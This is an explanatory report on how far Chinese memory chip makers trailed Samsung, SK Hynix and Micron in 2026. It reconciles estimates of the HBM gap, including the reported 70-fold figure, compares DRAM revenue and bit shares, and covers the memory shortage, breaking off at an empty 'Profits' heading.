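# The memory chip gap between Chinese producers and Samsung and SK Hynix in 2026

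## What are memory chips, and why does AI need them?

Memory chips are the semiconductors that hold data in computers, phones and data centres, while logic chips do the calculating. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, lead the world in making memory chips, and China has been building its own industry. How far that industry still lagged in 2026 depends on the measure used. The New York Times reported an estimate in February that companies outside China would make 70 times as much memory capacity that year as Chinese companies. Yet Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts a single Chinese company's share of world revenue from ordinary working memory at 10% in the second quarter. The figures differ partly because "memory" covers products that vary enormously in speed and price.

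### DRAM, flash and high-bandwidth memory

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is a computer's fast working memory. It holds the data that running programs are using and loses it when the power goes off. NAND flash is much slower but keeps its contents without power, so manufacturers use it for storage in solid-state drives and phones. Almost every device has both. A phone, for example, stores its photos in flash and copies one into DRAM when the owner opens it.

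Personal computers and servers mostly use a standard type of DRAM called DDR, now in its fifth generation, DDR5. Phones use LPDDR, which draws less power. AI processors mostly use high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking several DRAM dies (a die is one piece of patterned silicon) on a base die, which routes data between the stack and the processor.

The stack then goes directly beside the processor, and a very large number of wires connects the two. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), a primer from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the number at more than a thousand for each stack of HBM3E, a recent generation. An ordinary circuit board cannot carry wiring that dense, so chip makers mount the processor and the memory together on an interposer, a thin layer with extremely fine wiring.

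Each of these products has a capacity, which is the amount of data it can hold, and a bandwidth, which is the amount it can deliver per second. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives ballpark figures for both. Dividing capacity by bandwidth gives the time it takes to read the whole memory once.

| Product | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Time to read it all |
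|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM4 stack | 48 | 1,638 | 0.03 seconds |
| One DDR5 module | 64 | 51 | 1.3 seconds |
| One LPDDR5 module | 16 | 51 | 0.3 seconds |
| One flash card | 4,096 | 4 | 17 minutes |

The DDR5 module holds a third more data than the HBM stack but delivers data at about a thirtieth of the speed. No designer of a leading AI chip would rank the module higher, so gigabytes alone are a poor way to compare the two.

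HBM has advanced in generations, rather as mobile networks went from 4G to 5G, a comparison that AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) draws. The bandwidth of a stack is the number of its data pins times the speed of each pin, divided by eight to turn bits into bytes. For HBM3E that is 1,024 pins at 9.8 gigabits per second, or 1,254 gigabytes per second. HBM4 has 2,048 pins. The main steps, with the maximum figures that Ma and Patterson list, are these:

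| Generation | Introduced | Bandwidth per stack (GB per second) | Capacity per stack (GB) | Nvidia chip that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 | 8 | V100 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 | 24 | A100 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 | 24 | H100 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 | 48 | B100 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 64 | R100 |

Individual products vary around these values. The HBM4 stack in the earlier comparison runs at only 6.4 gigabits per second per pin, while the American memory maker Micron advertises over 2.8 terabytes (2,800 gigabytes) per second for its HBM4, or about 11 gigabits per second per pin. An enhanced version, HBM4E, comes next.

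### The three inputs of an AI chip

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, lists three inputs that every finished AI chip requires: a logic die, which does the arithmetic; high-bandwidth memory (HBM); and advanced packaging, which joins the logic and memory on an interposer. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs, has almost 90% of the world's capacity for leading-edge logic and packages nearly all the leading American AI chips.

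None of the three can replace another. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, joins two logic dies to eight stacks of HBM. Suppose a company has 2 million of these logic dies, 4 million HBM stacks and enough packaging capacity for 900,000 chips. It has enough logic dies for 1 million chips but enough HBM for only 500,000, so it can finish only 500,000. Another million logic dies would not raise that number, but another 800,000 HBM stacks would let the company finish 100,000 more chips.

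The scarcest input can differ between companies. IFP reported in March 2026 that American chip designers faced shortages of all three inputs: TSMC's chief executive had put demand for its 3-nanometre wafers at three times capacity, the big HBM makers had sold their whole output for the year, and TSMC had more packaging orders than it could fill. The research group Epoch AI identifies HBM as the input that limits production for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

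### Why memory limits AI

A language model writes its answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, the numbers that training has fixed, sit in the chip's memory, and to produce one token the chip must read through them. It does not always need them all. Many recent models divide their weights among "experts" (DeepSeek-V3 has 256) and use only a few experts for any given token. The weights that take part are the active weights, and they set a ceiling on speed:

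tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ data read per token

Suppose a chip serving a single user must read the same 100 GB of active model weights from memory for every token. Nvidia's B300 reads 8 terabytes (8,000 GB) per second, so it can generate at most 80 tokens per second. Huawei's Ascend 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes per second, which limits it to 16. The 950PR has enough memory to hold the weights (128 GB), but it takes a sixteenth of a second to read them.

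Faster arithmetic would not speed up either chip. In a common compact format, each weight takes up half a byte, so 100 GB holds 200 billion weights. Generating a token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 400 billion operations. Epoch AI gives the B300 a theoretical peak of 13.5 quadrillion operations per second in this format, enough for about 34,000 tokens per second. Bandwidth limits it to 80 tokens per second, so the chip would use about a quarter of one percent of its arithmetic capacity.

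In real use, the chip must also read the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for the conversation so far, which grows with every token. If a long conversation has built up a cache of 25 GB, the chip reads 125 GB per token, and the two limits fall to 64 and about 13 tokens per second. Operators raise total output by serving many users in one batch, so that a single pass through the weights produces a token for each of them. Fifty users on the B300 could together receive up to 4,000 tokens per second if their caches were negligible, though none of them would get more than 80.

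*SPAD* (2025), a proposal for specialised AI hardware, modelled an Nvidia H100 and found that the arithmetic units become the limit when batches are large enough. But users share only the weights, and each has their own cache. The step that reads those caches stays limited by bandwidth at any batch size, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field.

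All of this concerns decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer one token at a time. Decode follows prefill, in which the chip processes the user's prompt. Because the whole prompt is available from the start, the chip can process all its tokens at once, using each weight it fetches for all of them. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the B300 would need about 0.013 seconds to read the 100 GB of weights and at least 0.06 seconds to do the arithmetic. The 950PR, with a peak of 2 quadrillion operations per second, would need about 0.06 seconds to read the weights and 0.4 seconds to do the arithmetic. Arithmetic is therefore usually the bottleneck in prefill, though this is less true for very short or very long prompts. *SPAD* found that very short prompts, of around 64 tokens, make too little use of each weight, and that very long ones put extra pressure on memory.

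Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, where its low bandwidth matters least. The figure of 16 tokens per second is for a task meant for its sister model, the 950DT, which has HBM. The 950DT reads 4 terabytes per second, which limits it to 40 tokens per second.

Training a model resembles prefill more than decode, and Patel and colleagues describe it as more often limited by arithmetic. They add that reinforcement learning has made the distinction less clear. In reinforcement learning, the model generates large amounts of text, which requires decode, and learns from the graded results.

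Processors' arithmetic speed has grown faster than their memory bandwidth, a growing imbalance that engineers call the memory wall. Ma and Patterson report that the speed of Nvidia's processors at one standard kind of arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

### The producers

Samsung, the world's largest memory maker, and SK Hynix both produce DRAM, flash and HBM. SK Hynix made the first HBM chip in 2013 after developing the technology with the American processor company AMD, and it is now Nvidia's main HBM supplier. Micron is the only large memory manufacturer based in the United States. The three companies account for essentially all the HBM revenue that Counterpoint Research tracks. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of it, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%.

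*The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, names two main Chinese manufacturers. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) makes DRAM and ranks fourth in the world; it is the company with the 10% share. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* (2026) reports that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) makes NAND flash. In the third quarter of 2026, it ranked third in the world by bits shipped but fifth by revenue because its chips sell for less and few go into servers, according to Choi's *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (2026).

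XMC, a smaller Chinese company based in Wuhan, makes HBM wafers for Huawei. JHICC, a smaller Chinese DRAM maker in Fujian province, is among the firms that Epoch AI expects to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030.

Samsung and SK Hynix run large plants in China (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). A comparison by ownership counts the memory from those plants as Korean, even though it is made in China.

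### Nodes, yield and wafer starts

DRAM makers call each generation of their manufacturing process a node. The recent nodes are, in order, 1x, 1y, 1z, 1α, 1β and 1γ, and each fits more bits into the same area of silicon than the one before. Samsung and SK Hynix write the last three as 1a, 1b and 1c. The "1" originally indicated a size between 10 and 19 nanometres, but the letters do not stand for exact measurements. By the third quarter of 2025, the three leading makers were concentrating on 1c and 1γ, according to DIGITIMES's *Global top-3 memory maker status, 3Q25*.

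Nodes and HBM generations advance separately, so a new HBM generation can use dies made on an existing node. IFP notes that SK Hynix and Micron make the DRAM dies for HBM4 on the same nodes as those for HBM3E.

Yield is the share of dies, stacks or finished chips that work. Defects are spread roughly evenly across the silicon, so a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die. Stacking lowers yield further because one bad joint can ruin the whole stack. Patel and colleagues give a simplified example in which each joint succeeds 99% of the time. A stack of eight DRAM dies then works in 0.99⁸, or 92%, of cases. For twelve dies, the same calculation gives 89%, though they print 87%. Yields on a new product can be far lower. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reported yields of 20% to 30% for CXMT's HBM3E. At 25%, a maker has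 to start four units for each one it can sell.

A memory factory's capacity is usually measured in wafer starts per month, the number of silicon discs it begins to process each month. OpenAI reportedly signed agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* equates that to roughly 40% of world output, which implies a world total of about 2.25 million wafers a month.

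Wafer starts measure a factory's size, not its output. Output in bits is the number of wafers, times the bits on each wafer, times the yield. If two factories each start 100,000 wafers a month, but the first uses a node that fits twice as many bits on a wafer and 90% of its dies work against 60% at the second, the first ships three times as much memory. HBM also holds fewer bits per wafer than ordinary DRAM because its dies give up space to the vertical connections that run through the stack. Patel and colleagues put SK Hynix's HBM3 at 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, against 0.296 for the company's 1z DDR4 die, so a wafer of that HBM holds little more than half as many bits, even before any losses in stacking.

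## What did the New York Times report, and what does "70 times" measure?

The 70-fold gap is almost certainly in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and cannot describe memory as a whole. The New York Times did not specify a type of memory, but the analyst who gave the newspaper its figure had co-written a report four months earlier that gave the same figure for HBM for the same year. Later estimates suggest that the gap over 2026 is at least as large.

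### Two figures from one analyst

In *How China Built a Chip Industry, and Why It's Still Not Enough*, published on 14 February 2026, Tobin (2026) described an industry with plenty of money and too few advanced chips. The Chinese government had spent more than $150 billion over more than a decade trying to make such chips at home. The total may be far higher, according to Tom's Hardware, because state-linked and private companies have also invested tens of billions of dollars. Huawei had said it would need almost two more years to match the chips Nvidia was already selling.

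Tobin cited two figures for 2026 from Tim Fist, a director at the Institute for Progress (IFP): Chinese companies would most likely make 2% as many AI chips as foreign firms, and companies outside China would make 70 times as much "memory storage capacity" as Chinese chip makers. Tobin identified Samsung and SK Hynix as the leading memory makers but gave no figure for either.

Both numbers go back to the autumn of 2025. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025), an IFP report that Fist co-wrote, put Huawei's 2026 output at 1% to 2% of American output. It measured output not in chips but in B300-equivalents, a unit of processing power based on Nvidia's flagship. Five of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips equal one B300. American companies would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. For China as a whole, the report assumed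 that all other Chinese designers together make half as much as Huawei and used a figure of 167,000, which is 2.4% of the American total.

The phrase "2 percent as many A.I. chips" is therefore loose. In a June 2026 Hudson Institute text, David Feith cited the same IFP estimate more exactly, as a share of "advanced AI computing capacity". The gap in the number of chips is much smaller. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, a ratio of about one to four. But Huawei's chips are so much weaker that their total computing power is less than 4% of that of Nvidia's chips.

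That 4% is also roughly consistent with the Times's 2%, because Nvidia is only part of the foreign industry. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts Nvidia at 63% of the computing power that American companies will produce in 2026. Huawei's output would then be about 2.4% of the American total. In March 2026, IFP estimated that a million of Nvidia's H200 chips would have about four times the computing power of everything China could make that year. At the October report's conversion rate, Chinese output would be about 66,000 B300-equivalents, or 1% of American output. So 2% is a fair round number for computing power.

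### Which memory the figure counts

The memory estimate is harder to interpret. "Storage" suggests flash, but the surrounding paragraphs are about AI chips, which points to HBM. "Capacity" can mean how much data the memory holds or how much memory a factory can make.

Most readings of "70 times" don't fit the market figures. If foreign companies make 70 times as much as Chinese ones, Chinese companies make 1.4% of the world's output (1/71). In ordinary DRAM, CXMT alone has about a tenth of world revenue, so its rivals together earn about nine times as much as it does. For those rivals to ship 70 times as many bits, CXMT would have to charge nearly eight times their price per bit, which no company selling a standard product could do.

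The figure does not fit flash output either. China could hardly make only 1.4% of the world's flash when YMTC, a Chinese company, is the third-largest producer by bits. It also does not fit total memory output, because flash makes up most of that by bits.

HBM does fit the figure. Adamson and colleagues project that the United States will make 70 times as much HBM as China in 2026. IFP's December report on Hopper chips also refers readers to the October report for its HBM figures. Tobin cites neither report, so the link between the newspaper's figure and the October report remains an inference. But the analyst, number and year all match, and no other kind of memory has a ratio close to 70.

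### The sum behind 70

The October calculation starts from two forecasts by other firms. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research company, expected world HBM shipments of 30 billion gigabits in 2026. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make 2.2 million HBM stacks. Adamson and colleagues assumed that each would be an HBM3 stack of twelve DRAM dies holding 24 GB. Converted to gigabits, the sum is:

2.2 million stacks × 24 GB × 8 = 0.42 billion gigabits

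(30 billion − 0.42 billion) ÷ 0.42 billion ≈ 70

"Capacity" here therefore means the amount of data that a year's output of HBM can hold. It does not measure factories or speed.

Adamson and colleagues describe the lead as American, but they calculate it by crediting the United States with all the HBM that CXMT does not make, most of which is Korean. If each company's share of HBM bits matches its share of second-quarter HBM revenue, which was half for SK Hynix and a third for Samsung, a 70-fold gap means that SK Hynix makes about 35 times as much HBM as China and Samsung about 23 times as much. Micron makes the rest.

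An error in the world total would change the ratio only slightly. If TrendForce's forecast is wrong by 10% in either direction, the ratio moves to 63 or 77. The Chinese figure matters far more, because it is small and was changing very fast. SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT made 40,000 stacks in 2025, so the forecast of 2.2 million for 2026 required a 55-fold increase. Adamson and colleagues put the gap for 2025 at 3,090 to one. The gap in 2026 would be about 141 if CXMT made only half the forecast number of stacks, and about 35 if it made twice as many.

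Two of the assumptions about Chinese output are open to question, and changing one raises the gap while changing the other lowers it. The first is that CXMT's stacks have twelve dies. Epoch AI considers it more likely that CXMT is mass-producing stacks of eight. With the 2 GB dies that the October sum implies, a stack of eight holds 16 GB, and the gap rises to about 106 times. Epoch AI still arrives at 24 GB per stack because it assumes 3 GB dies. The second assumption is that CXMT is the only Chinese producer. XMC also makes HBM, and if its output is a tenth of CXMT's, as Epoch AI assumes, the gap falls to about 64 times.

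The estimate covers only what Chinese factories make. It excludes the foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before American export controls took effect and any smuggled in since. Adamson and colleagues calculate that 2.2 million stacks would be enough for 275,000 Ascend 910C chips, which have eight stacks each. Those chips would equal 55,000 B300-equivalents, or 0.8% of American output. A Chinese total of 2% therefore depends on stockpiled or smuggled HBM, or on chips that use another kind of memory.

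### Epoch AI's 73

Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers. That figure is close to IFP's 70 only by coincidence, because it compares two buyers, whereas IFP compares all foreign makers with one Chinese maker.

Epoch AI's model starts from SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and would be starting 30,000 a month in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the second rate at the end of 2026. It also allows five months to turn a new wafer into a finished AI chip, so a chip completed in December began as a wafer in July. Together, these assumptions cut the model's estimate of how many chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026 by three quarters.

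An example shows why the cut is so large. Suppose CXMT's HBM wafer starts rise in a straight line from 5,000 a month in January to 30,000 a month at the end of December. CXMT would then start about 86,000 wafers from January through July. With a few thousand more from late 2025, around 90,000 wafers could end up in chips during 2026. A factory running at 30,000 a month all year would start 360,000.

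The model then accounts for losses in making wafers into working stacks and in packaging those stacks into chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei receives 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's. By this estimate, Huawei gets enough HBM for about 240,000 Ascend 950DT chips, in a version with 96 GB each. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis's industry-wide wafer figures and assumes that Nvidia takes 52% of the world's HBM.

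A simpler calculation using the chip counts gives nearly the same ratio. Nvidia's output in 2026 is mainly the B300 and its successor, Rubin, each of which has 288 GB of memory.

Nvidia: 5.9 million chips × 288 GB ≈ 1,700 million GB

Huawei: 240,000 chips × 96 GB ≈ 23 million GB

The first is about 74 times the second. A small difference from 73 is expected because some of Nvidia's chips have less memory than the B300 and Epoch AI used unrounded numbers.

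Comparing this with IFP's figure requires adding the HBM that goes to other buyers. Nvidia's 1,700 million GB is 52% of the world's supply, so the total is about 3,270 million GB. In China, for every ten units of HBM that CXMT makes, XMC makes one, and Huawei receives 8.5 of those eleven, or 77%, which puts total Chinese output at about 30 million GB. Foreign makers therefore produce close to 110 times as much HBM as Chinese makers. The gap between the makers is wider than the gap between the two buyers because Huawei takes a larger share of Chinese supply than Nvidia takes of the world's.

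This calculation gives a plausible world total of about 26 billion gigabits. TrendForce forecast 30 billion, but some difference is expected because Epoch AI counts memory in finished chips while TrendForce counts HBM shipments. But the Chinese total, about 1.2 million stacks of 24 GB, is little more than half of what SemiAnalysis forecast for CXMT alone in September 2025.

Some of that difference arises because IFP's 2.2 million are stacks made, while the 1.2 million are stacks in working AI chips. Packaging ruins some stacks, and Epoch AI assumes an 80% packaging yield for an earlier Huawei chip. If packaging ruins a fifth of Chinese stacks but hardly any foreign ones, the gap in stacks made is closer to 90 times than 110. Timing also contributes because output is rising so quickly. A stack that CXMT finishes in December 2026 counts toward that year's HBM production but will not be in an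 AI chip until 2027.

Epoch AI finds that the gap for 2026 is 71-fold in total bandwidth, slightly smaller than the 73-fold gap in capacity. Although Chinese HBM is of an older generation, Huawei's chips get slightly more bandwidth from each gigabyte than Nvidia's do on average.

### A much higher estimate of Chinese output

Grunewald and Akula published a higher forecast for China in AI Frontiers twelve days before the Times article appeared. Their best guess was that Chinese manufacturers would produce about 7 million HBM dies in 2026, most of them HBM3. They thought this would be enough for about 600,000 AI chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, but called the estimates "highly uncertain".

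The word "dies" must be a slip for "stacks". Grunewald and Akula assume eight stacks per AI chip and a 70% yield in packaging. Seven million stacks would be enough for 875,000 chips, of which about 610,000 would work, which matches their figure. Seven million dies, at eight per stack, would make only 875,000 stacks, enough for about 77,000 working chips.

The ratio depends heavily on the unit. Seven million stacks of 24 GB hold 1.34 billion gigabits, which reduces the foreign lead to about 21 times when compared with TrendForce's world total. With 16 GB stacks, the lead is about 32 times. With single dies of 2 GB, it would be more than 260 times. A reader who took the published wording literally would conclude that China was much further behind than Grunewald and Akula believed.

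The 90,000 wafers in the earlier example could not have yielded 7 million stacks if CXMT matched the density of SK Hynix's HBM3. That memory holds 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, so a standard 300-millimetre wafer, with an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, holds about 1,400 GB, enough for 59 stacks of 24 GB. At that density, 90,000 wafers would yield at most 5.3 million stacks, and only if every die and every joint worked. Allowing four months instead of five, because a stack is ready before the chip that uses it, raises the ceiling to about 6.4 million. To reach 7 million, CXMT would have needed either to run at its year-end rate from the beginning and turn a third of its potential output into good stacks, or to put far more wafers into HBM than SemiAnalysis thinks it did.

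Stacks of 16 GB would ease the problem, since a wafer holds 88 of them, but nearly nine in ten would still have to work. CXMT's reported yields of 20% to 30% on HBM3E are far below that. HBM3 is older and probably easier to make, but its yield would have to be much higher than HBM3E's.

The same test applies to the other two estimates. The last column shows the share of the 5.3 million-stack ceiling that each would need.

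| Estimate for 2026 | Chinese HBM, in stacks of 24 GB | Foreign output as a multiple of Chinese | Yield needed from 90,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamson and colleagues, October 2025 | 2.2 million (CXMT only) | 70 | 42% |
| AI Frontiers, February 2026 | 7 million | 21 | Over 100% |
| Epoch AI, later in 2026 | 1.2 million, in finished chips | 110 | 21% |

Epoch AI's figure requires the lowest yield from CXMT, at 21%, which excludes XMC's share and includes packaging losses. IFP's figure requires a yield that is high for a new producer but not implausible. These percentages are lower limits, because CXMT probably fits fewer bits on a wafer than SK Hynix does and would need a higher yield to compensate.

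Grunewald and Akula also report that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron control 97% of the wafers that go into HBM. If the remaining 3% is Chinese, the foreign lead in wafers is about 32-fold. The lead in usable memory could be much larger. It would be about 64-fold if a Chinese wafer yielded half as much good HBM as a foreign one, and about 96-fold if it yielded a third as much.

### The forecast in December 2026

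With the year nearly over, the 70-fold figure looks about right in scale and, if anything, understates the gap. It was based on a forecast of 2.2 million stacks from CXMT, and Epoch AI's later estimate implies fewer. Product news also suggests that Chinese HBM output is low. CXMT had begun making HBM3E only in small quantities, and Huawei scheduled the 950DT, the chip meant to use Chinese HBM, for the fourth quarter. In September, DIGITIMES reported that Chinese memory makers were gaining ground in low-power DRAM and advanced flash, "with HBM still the test".

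The agreement between IFP and Epoch AI is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on SemiAnalysis for their view of CXMT. IFP uses its forecast of stacks, and Epoch AI uses its estimates of wafers. If SemiAnalysis has misjudged how much of CXMT's factory space goes to HBM, both are wrong in the same direction. All three estimates are forecasts or models, not counts of stacks that left a Chinese factory. A gap of 40 or 150 times would not be very surprising, but a gap of 10 times over the whole year would be, because CXMT would have needed to make about 14 million stacks, twice Grunewald and Akula's figure.

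An annual ratio also hides how quickly the gap was narrowing. In the straight-line example, AI chips finished in December come from about 18,500 wafers started in July, while those finished in an average month of 2026 come from 7,500. If foreign output and everyone's yields had stayed the same all year, a gap of 110 times for the year would have narrowed to about 45 times by December. Foreign output also grew, and Samsung planned to add nearly 50% to its HBM capacity by the end of the year, according to IFP. The true December figure would therefore be somewhat higher, but still well below the average for the year.

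## How large is the gap in ordinary DRAM and in flash?

The gap is much smaller outside HBM. In the third quarter of 2026, foreign companies together earned about ten times as much from DRAM as CXMT did, and Samsung alone outsold CXMT in DRAM by four to one. In the same quarter, foreign companies shipped about five times as many bits of flash as YMTC.

### Shares of DRAM revenue

Counterpoint Research tracks each maker's share of world DRAM revenue, including revenue from HBM. The newest figures are in a South Korean news report, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026).

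| Maker | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 33% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| SK Hynix | 33% | 32% | 29% | 25% | 29% |
| Micron | 26% | 22% | 22% | 24% | 21% |
| CXMT | 5% | 8% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

CXMT's share nearly doubled in a year but slipped by a point in the latest quarter because the world market grew faster than the company did. CXMT's revenue rose 19% from the second quarter, to 118.71 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), according to Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. Counterpoint expects CXMT's share to stay under pressure in the fourth quarter as its rivals ship more of the higher-priced HBM4, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

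Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports TrendForce's revenue figures, published on 1 December, which put the world market at $192.6 billion. Samsung earned $72.8 billion, SK Hynix $55.3 billion and Micron $39.8 billion, while three smaller Taiwanese makers (Nanya, Winbond and PSMC) earned $5.9 billion between them. That leaves $18.8 billion for everyone else. CXMT's own accounts show revenue of $17.8 billion, or about 9% of the market, which matches Counterpoint's finding. China's other DRAM makers can therefore have earned at most about $1 billion, so CXMT is a good stand-in for China as a whole in ordinary DRAM.

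Early estimates of CXMT's share of the DRAM market can be too low. TweakTown's *Samsung leads the DRAM market in 2026 as China's CXMT gains ground* gives Counterpoint's first estimate for the second quarter, 7%, which Counterpoint later raised to 10%. CXMT's accounts support the higher number. Its 19% growth in the third quarter implies second-quarter sales of about 100 billion yuan, or $15 billion. TrendForce's growth rate implies a world market of about $155 billion in that quarter, so CXMT's share was just under 10%.

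### From revenue to bits

Revenue is output in bits times the price per bit. A maker that uses an older node or sells cheaper products can have quite different shares of the world's wafers, bits and revenue.

A DRAM maker's share of revenue can change much more than its output. SK Hynix's share fell from 39% in the second quarter of 2025 to 25% a year later, though its production capacity did not shrink by a similar proportion. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* attributes the company's slow price growth in the second quarter of 2026 to the structure of its long-term contracts. Its share recovered to 29% in the next quarter as its prices caught up.

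For the third quarter, Counterpoint gives both total revenue, about $200 billion, and an average price, $1.90 per gigabit. Dividing one by the other gives the number of bits:

World: $200 billion ÷ $1.90 ≈ 105 billion gigabits

CXMT: $17.8 billion ÷ $1.90 ≈ 9.4 billion gigabits

The other makers then shipped about 96 billion gigabits, ten times as much as CXMT. Samsung shipped about four times as much as CXMT, and SK Hynix about three times as much.

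This calculation assumes that CXMT charges the average price. If it charges 20% less per gigabit than its rivals, the same revenue represents more memory, and the gap narrows to about eight to one. If it charges 20% more, the gap widens to about twelve to one.

CXMT's average price could be lower than the leaders' because it sells very little HBM, and Evertiq reports that growing HBM4 shipments raised Samsung's average price. But long-term agreements cap prices on nearly half of the volume that buyers procure, so a company with fewer such agreements could be charging more than the leaders for the same product. CXMT does not seem to sell at a discount, as memory vendors at Computex told Wccftech that its DDR5 prices matched those of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Ten to one is a reasonable central estimate, and anything from eight to twelve would fit the evidence.

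### Has CXMT caught up with Micron?

In August 2026, a forecast from Citrini Research, an investment research firm, suggested that CXMT had almost caught up with Micron in memory capacity. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* gives the firm's estimates of how many DRAM wafers each company will be able to start per month at the end of the year. The last two columns below show revenue, from TrendForce or CXMT itself, and that revenue divided by three months of wafers at the estimated rate.

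| Maker | Wafer starts per month, end of 2026 | DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 | Revenue per wafer of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 720,000 | $72.8 billion | $33,700 |
| SK Hynix | 590,000 | $55.3 billion | $31,300 |
| Micron | 375,000 | $39.8 billion | $35,300 |
| CXMT | 350,000 | $17.8 billion | $17,000 |

By this measure CXMT has 93% of Micron's capacity, but it earned only 45% of Micron's DRAM revenue. CXMT earned about half as much revenue per wafer of capacity as the other three companies.

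Timing partly explains the difference. CXMT was still expanding, and the chips it sold in the third quarter began as wafers months earlier, when it had less capacity than it will have in December. If it was then starting, say, 250,000 wafers a month, its revenue per wafer would be about $23,700. That is still almost 30% less than the three leaders earned, even without a similar adjustment to their figures.

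An older node, which fits fewer bits on each wafer, would also lower CXMT's revenue per wafer, but it could not explain the whole difference. At the average price of $1.90 per gigabit, CXMT's third-quarter sales come to about 8,900 gigabits for each of the 1.05 million wafers it could start in three months at the forecast rate. At the density of SK Hynix's 1z DDR4, which is three nodes behind the newest, a wafer would hold about 20,900 gigabits before any losses. CXMT would need a very poor process to get less than half of that. More likely, it was starting far fewer than 350,000 wafers a month when it made those chips, or it sold them for less than the average price. If the price was the reason, the gap in bits is smaller than ten to one.

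Citrini's figures are plausible as a set. The four companies' capacities add up to just over 2 million wafers a month, close to the world total of about 2.25 million that CSIS's account of the OpenAI agreements implies. CXMT may well end 2026 with nearly as much production capacity as Micron, though it was not close to Micron in memory sold. Tom's Hardware's headline suggests that China could become the world's second-largest DRAM producer, but that ranking is by country, and CXMT would still be fourth among companies.

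### The shortage

Memory was very scarce in 2026. DRAM sales were $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Maintains Top DRAM Market Share for Third Consecutive Quarter*. Quarterly sales more than quadrupled in a year, almost entirely because prices rose. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports Counterpoint's estimate that revenue rose 369% while shipments rose only about 4%. Even if the number of bits sold had grown by a fifth, the average price per bit would have had to rise almost fourfold.

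The squeeze on ordinary DRAM began with HBM, which Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron prioritized, as CSIS describes. Each wafer they moved to HBM came out of the supply for phones, laptops and cars. HBM also holds fewer bits per wafer. At the densities of SK Hynix's 1z DDR4 and HBM3, moving 100,000 wafers a month from ordinary DRAM to HBM removes about 2.1 billion gigabits of ordinary memory a month and adds at most 1.1 billion gigabits of HBM. That loss is about 6% of the DRAM the world was shipping. Makers could not quickly replace it because factories take years to build.

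AI companies were also buying ordinary DRAM, in addition to HBM. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) describes cloud companies expanding from AI servers to general-purpose ones in late 2025 and placing aggressive orders for standard server modules. These orders were still pushing prices up in the third quarter of 2026. AI agents need conventional processors as well as AI chips because they run programs and use tools. According to 凤凰网, Counterpoint estimates that cloud AI systems now have two graphics processors for every conventional one, down from four. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, each conventional processor comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

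As a result, HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell during an AI boom. HBM revenue nearly doubled over the year, but LPDDR revenue grew almost fivefold and DDR revenue sixfold. This was very lucky for CXMT, which makes hardly any HBM but could compete in DDR and LPDDR, where prices soared.

Buyers bore the cost. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will account for 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. Dell expected to raise its computer prices by 15% to 20%, and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said in June that the company could no longer shield its customers from the increases. TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM contract prices to rise another 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter. The increases are slowing because long-term agreements cap prices and because computer and phone makers are near the limit of what they can absorb.

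### Profits

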